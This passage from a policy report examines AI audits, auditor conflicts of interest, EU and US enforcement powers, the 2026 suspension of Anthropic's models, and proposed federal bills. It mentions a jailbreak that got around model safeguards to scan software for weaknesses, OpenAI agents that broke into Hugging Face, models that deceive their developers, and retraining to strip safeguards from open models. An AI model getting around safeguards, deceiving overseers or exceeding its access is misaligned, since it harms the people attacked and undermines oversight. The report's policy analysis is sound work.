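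OpenAI did not say publicly what information it meant, so outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Companies have good reasons to limit what an auditor learns, since an employee might reveal a customer's data or a security weakness unrelated to the investigation. But even if OpenAI was right about these three people, employees elsewhere may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor. This matters most for audits at level 2 and above, which rely on interviews to check whether a company follows its written policies.

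Clear agreements would reduce the risk. Brundage and colleagues want contracts to specify what information auditors may examine, how they must protect it and who settles disputes. A law could go further and forbid companies to punish employees for honestly answering an auditor's questions within that agreement. Under such a law, the auditor would face the penalty if confidential information leaked. California's SB 53 does not give employees this protection.

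### Speed and expertise against conflicts of interest

The main argument for private auditors is that governments hire slowly, pay less than AI companies and find it hard to keep up with new models. Private auditors who work with several developers can also compare their practices and spread good ones. Brundage and colleagues add that dividing the work among private auditors would keep any one institution from having too much power over AI. But they still want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

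Britain's experience weakens the argument about expertise, because AISI has recruited strong technical staff on public salaries. The argument is more convincing in the United States, where the testing centre's $10 million budget would pay for at most ten audits at level 2, with nothing left for its other work. Some of the plan's writers work for organisations that could earn money from audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain, though the writers may still be right about governments' weaknesses.

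Private auditors are scarce too. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a non-profit institute, AVERI, to promote independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). When it launched in January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors included the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, and employees of leading AI companies.

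Many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would forbid shareholdings only for the lead auditor and require everyone else to disclose theirs. This compromise is reasonable for a specialist who tests one narrow risk, but less reasonable for someone who helps write the overall conclusion.

Standards are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum, a new group of evaluation organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, forbids payment that depends on the results and leaves evaluators free to choose their methods. These rules would prevent the crudest abuses, but an auditor could still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh, which was the problem in Gujarat.

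Governments can deal with that problem before they have good technical standards. A public body could collect the levy, assign each developer an auditor for several years and recheck part of the work, while the auditors develop better tests. This would be easier before developers and auditors have established long relationships. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The six companies have promised to hire their own auditors by the same date.

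## Acting on what monitoring finds

An auditor's report changes little unless someone has the power and the will to act on it. Governments can respond to a bad finding in many ways, from publishing a test score to stopping a training run. Mild responses need little evidence, but companies can often ignore them. Strong ones can prevent serious harm but do a lot of damage if the evidence is wrong.

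### The range of responses

| Response | Evidence it needs | Speed | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results | A test that others can check | Days, but buyers may take months to react | Unfair damage to a company's reputation | Buyers keep choosing a worse product |
| Request documents | A reason to ask | Weeks | Staff time; a risk of leaks | Officials miss a problem the company knows about |
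| Inspect | Gaps or contradictions in the documents | Weeks to months | Disruption and legal fees | The company can hide the problem |
| Order a correction | A fault and a workable repair | Days to months | The repair may cause new faults | The harm continues |
| Fine | Proof that the company broke a rule | Often years | An innocent company pays, though a court can return the money | Breaking the rule stays profitable |
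| Restrict or withdraw a product | Serious harm, or a strong sign of it | Hours, if the developer hosts the model | Users lose a useful product | More people get hurt |
| Refuse release | Depends on who has to prove what | Immediate | The public waits for benefits, including repairs | A dangerous model reaches the public |
| Halt training | Worrying results from earlier versions | Hours | Idle computers and lost ground to competitors | The company may build a model it cannot control |

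Officials often start with mild responses because these can produce the evidence for stronger ones. Suppose a hiring tool selects older applicants at 60% of the rate of younger ones. The regulator can request the employer's records and may find that the tool marks people down for employment gaps that have nothing to do with the job. It can then order the employer to remove that factor without withdrawing the whole tool. If a model is helping people make a weapon, however, starting with mild responses would waste time.

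Italy restricted ChatGPT much sooner than it fined the developer, OpenAI. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The authority announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, 21 months after its order.

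When officials consider delaying a release, they can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a month's delay would cost the public $500 million in lost benefits, and the developer could use the month to fix a fault that might cause $50 billion of damage. If *p* is the probability that the fault would cause this damage, the delay is worthwhile when

*p* × $50 billion > $500 million,

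which means when *p* is above 1%. Officials will seldom know any of these numbers well. Still, it can be reasonable to delay a release on evidence far too weak to justify a fine, as long as the delay is short and the developer uses it to fix the fault.

### Powers in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing to let officials evaluate a model. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the office can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

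The office's August requests for information seem to be the only public use of these powers so far. A fine is probably some way off. Under another new law, the Digital Services Act, the European Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

National authorities supervise most other AI systems. If an authority finds that a system breaks the law and endangers people's health, safety or rights, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, usually within 15 working days. It can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the law but is still dangerous, which could help against drift. Fines can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, and 3% or €15 million for most other violations. But until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027, the authorities have little to enforce beyond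 the bans and the transparency rules.

### Powers in the United States

California's SB 53 has much smaller penalties than the AI Act. In the summer of 2026 members of Congress were also working on a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that the draft would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million. Suppose that a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion breaks one rule for 90 days:

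| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as a single violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | $90 million | 0.45% |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | $600 million | 3% |

If breaking the rule let a company release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million, California's penalty would not deter the company even if it was certain to pay. The European maximum would deter it if the chance of paying was above one in six. California's Attorney General does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 yet, although the Midas Project has publicly accused OpenAI of violating it.

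Older American laws cover many of the everyday harms that SB 53 leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2023 the FTC settled a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had to delete the photographs and the algorithms built from them, and could not use face recognition for security for five years. But the company had stopped using the system in 2020, so the order came too late to help the customers the system had wrongly flagged.

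Discrimination law applies to software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by applying twice with different dates of birth and getting an interview only with the later date. States can also act when the federal government does not. In July 2025, three months after President Trump told federal agencies to abandon disparate impact, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, partly over the disparate impact of its lending model.

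These older laws depend heavily on who enforces them. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the resulting order because it no longer thought the complaint showed a violation.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

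The order followed the discovery of a *jailbreak*, a way around the models' safeguards, that let users scan software for weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too. It called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal* (2026). The government gave the company no specific details of its security concern (Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI Models* (2026)), so outsiders cannot judge who was right. If competing models did have the same flaw, attackers could have switched to one of them, and the order would have done little for security.

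The legal basis was export control. The government cited national security authorities, most likely including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's employees. The department can impose such a requirement on one company quickly, by letter, without first making a public rule. But Congress wrote the law to control who gets American technology, and it contains no test of whether an AI model is safe.

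It is unclear exactly how the suspension ended. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, so the government had lifted the ban on foreign access by then, or at least made exceptions.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the federal government clearer legal authority over frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

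| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Draft text published on 2 December | Announced on 3 December | July version in committee; since revised |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
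| Before release | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The developer needs a licence | No binding federal standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would fill a gap in California's law. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. The sponsors promise due process and want to limit emergency orders to "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

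The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim calls this a very long wait, given how fast AI is advancing. A regulator needs time to write standards and hire evaluators, but Congress could bring forward the simplest duties, such as giving officials access to models.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gave officials 180 days to write the main rules and large developers at least a year to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. It would revoke a verification organisation's licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the organisation had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This would give verifiers some reason to be strict.

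Under the July text, a model was safe enough if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefits, so the model would pass. Many people would not accept that risk, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the developer's customers and the damage fell on everyone else.

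That version would also have improved incident reporting. A developer would have had to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, while California requires a report only after death or injury. The June draft of the Great American AI Act did not require actual harm either, but it left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's list included both loss of control and deception. But like SB 53, the act defined catastrophic risk in a way that excludes unfair treatment.

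All three current bills leave stronger state laws in place, which is a recent change. In July, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws. A Senate draft from September would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed (ARI (2026)). Companies dislike the current approach because they may have to follow several sets of rules, but it means states could still enforce their own laws if a future administration stopped enforcing the federal one.

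### Halting training

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act expressly lets officials stop a training run. The SAFE AI Act would come close by letting the government's testing centre require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into development, and to keep a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim thinks the centre could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on computing power would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, because test scores depend heavily on how testers run the tests.

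A short halt to training may be less disruptive than it seems. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one, so they lose time and pay for idle computers but lose little of the work. A long halt is much more damaging, especially if foreign competitors keep going.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers systems that are already running. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The sponsors cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

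### Who has to prove what

Licensing has been controversial since at least 2023, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models. A licensing law requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a government that only has the power to block a model has to show that it is dangerous. This difference matters a lot when the evidence is weak, as it usually is for new models. Nobody can yet certify a frontier model as safe, so a very strict licensing law could stop every release, while a very demanding standard for blocking could let every model through because tests can seldom prove in advance that a catastrophe is coming.

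Anthropic has proposed a demanding standard for blocking a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft bill. Under the bill, a judge in Washington, DC could block a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The government would probably have struggled to meet this standard in June with a jailbreak that Anthropic called minor. Anthropic has an obvious interest in preventing another such order, but having a judge review the evidence is still a good idea. A lower threshold for short delays than for long bans would make the review more useful.

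### The case against strong powers

The most direct objection is that approval slows useful products. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps attackers, but it also helps people repair the weaknesses first, and the June order took Anthropic's models away from both. Supporters of approval reply that the law could set a deadline for the officials' decision. This works only if the regulator has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement of this kind "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If a release goes ahead automatically once the deadline passes, an understaffed office will approve models it has never examined, and if the release has to wait, the delays will grow.

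Critics also argue that *strong powers help large companies*. An audit that costs several million dollars is a minor expense for a developer with billions in revenue, but it could ruin a start-up. The usual reply is to exempt smaller companies. In its July version, the FRONTIER Act required verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. This would protect start-ups, but officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, a company below the thresholds could build a dangerous model without verification.

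Political misuse is a more serious objection. An official who can block models could punish a company whose chatbot criticises the government, or quickly approve a donor's product. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Politicians would have less influence over tests run by outside verifiers, but the government would still license the verifiers and decide what to block.

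The US government can already take AI models off the market. It did this to Anthropic's models without publishing its evidence or any criteria. A well-written law could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal, and could make emergency orders expire unless a judge renewed them. Hashim notes that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That would be an improvement if the law included these safeguards, but without them it would mostly make political misuse easier to defend in court.

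### Models that nobody can recall

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did. Waymo could similarly correct its robotaxis because it controlled the software in every car. A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights. Each download is a complete copy that works without an internet connection and that people can pass on, and the developer usually doesn't know who has one.

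In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found child abuse images in the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. In August 2024, Runway, a company that had helped develop the model, deleted its copy from Hugging Face, but other people's copies stayed online.

A recall order from the AI Office would have limited effect on a model that people have already downloaded. Officials could still stop cloud companies from offering it, forbid businesses to use it, and ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove it. These measures would reduce casual use and keep the model out of most commercial products, but they would do little to stop someone who already has a copy and wants to cause harm.

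Governments can also make the model less useful to criminals. If it helps people find weaknesses in software, officials can warn software makers before attackers exploit those weaknesses. If it helps design dangerous viruses, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers more carefully. Police can prosecute people who use a model to make fake nude images, whichever copy they used. The developer can publish a safer version, but users can keep using the old one.

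Officials who wrongly allow an open model to be published cannot reverse the mistake, but if they wrongly delay one for two months, the developer can still publish it afterwards. The public loses two months of benefits, which can be large because open models let small companies and independent researchers work without a big developer's permission. The case for approval before release is therefore much stronger for open models than for hosted ones. Tests before release should include versions that the testers have retrained to remove the safeguards, because other people will do the same.

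A developer could also offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, so that it could still switch the model off if serious problems appeared. This trial period would reveal ordinary faults and many kinds of misuse, but not what people might do after retraining the model.
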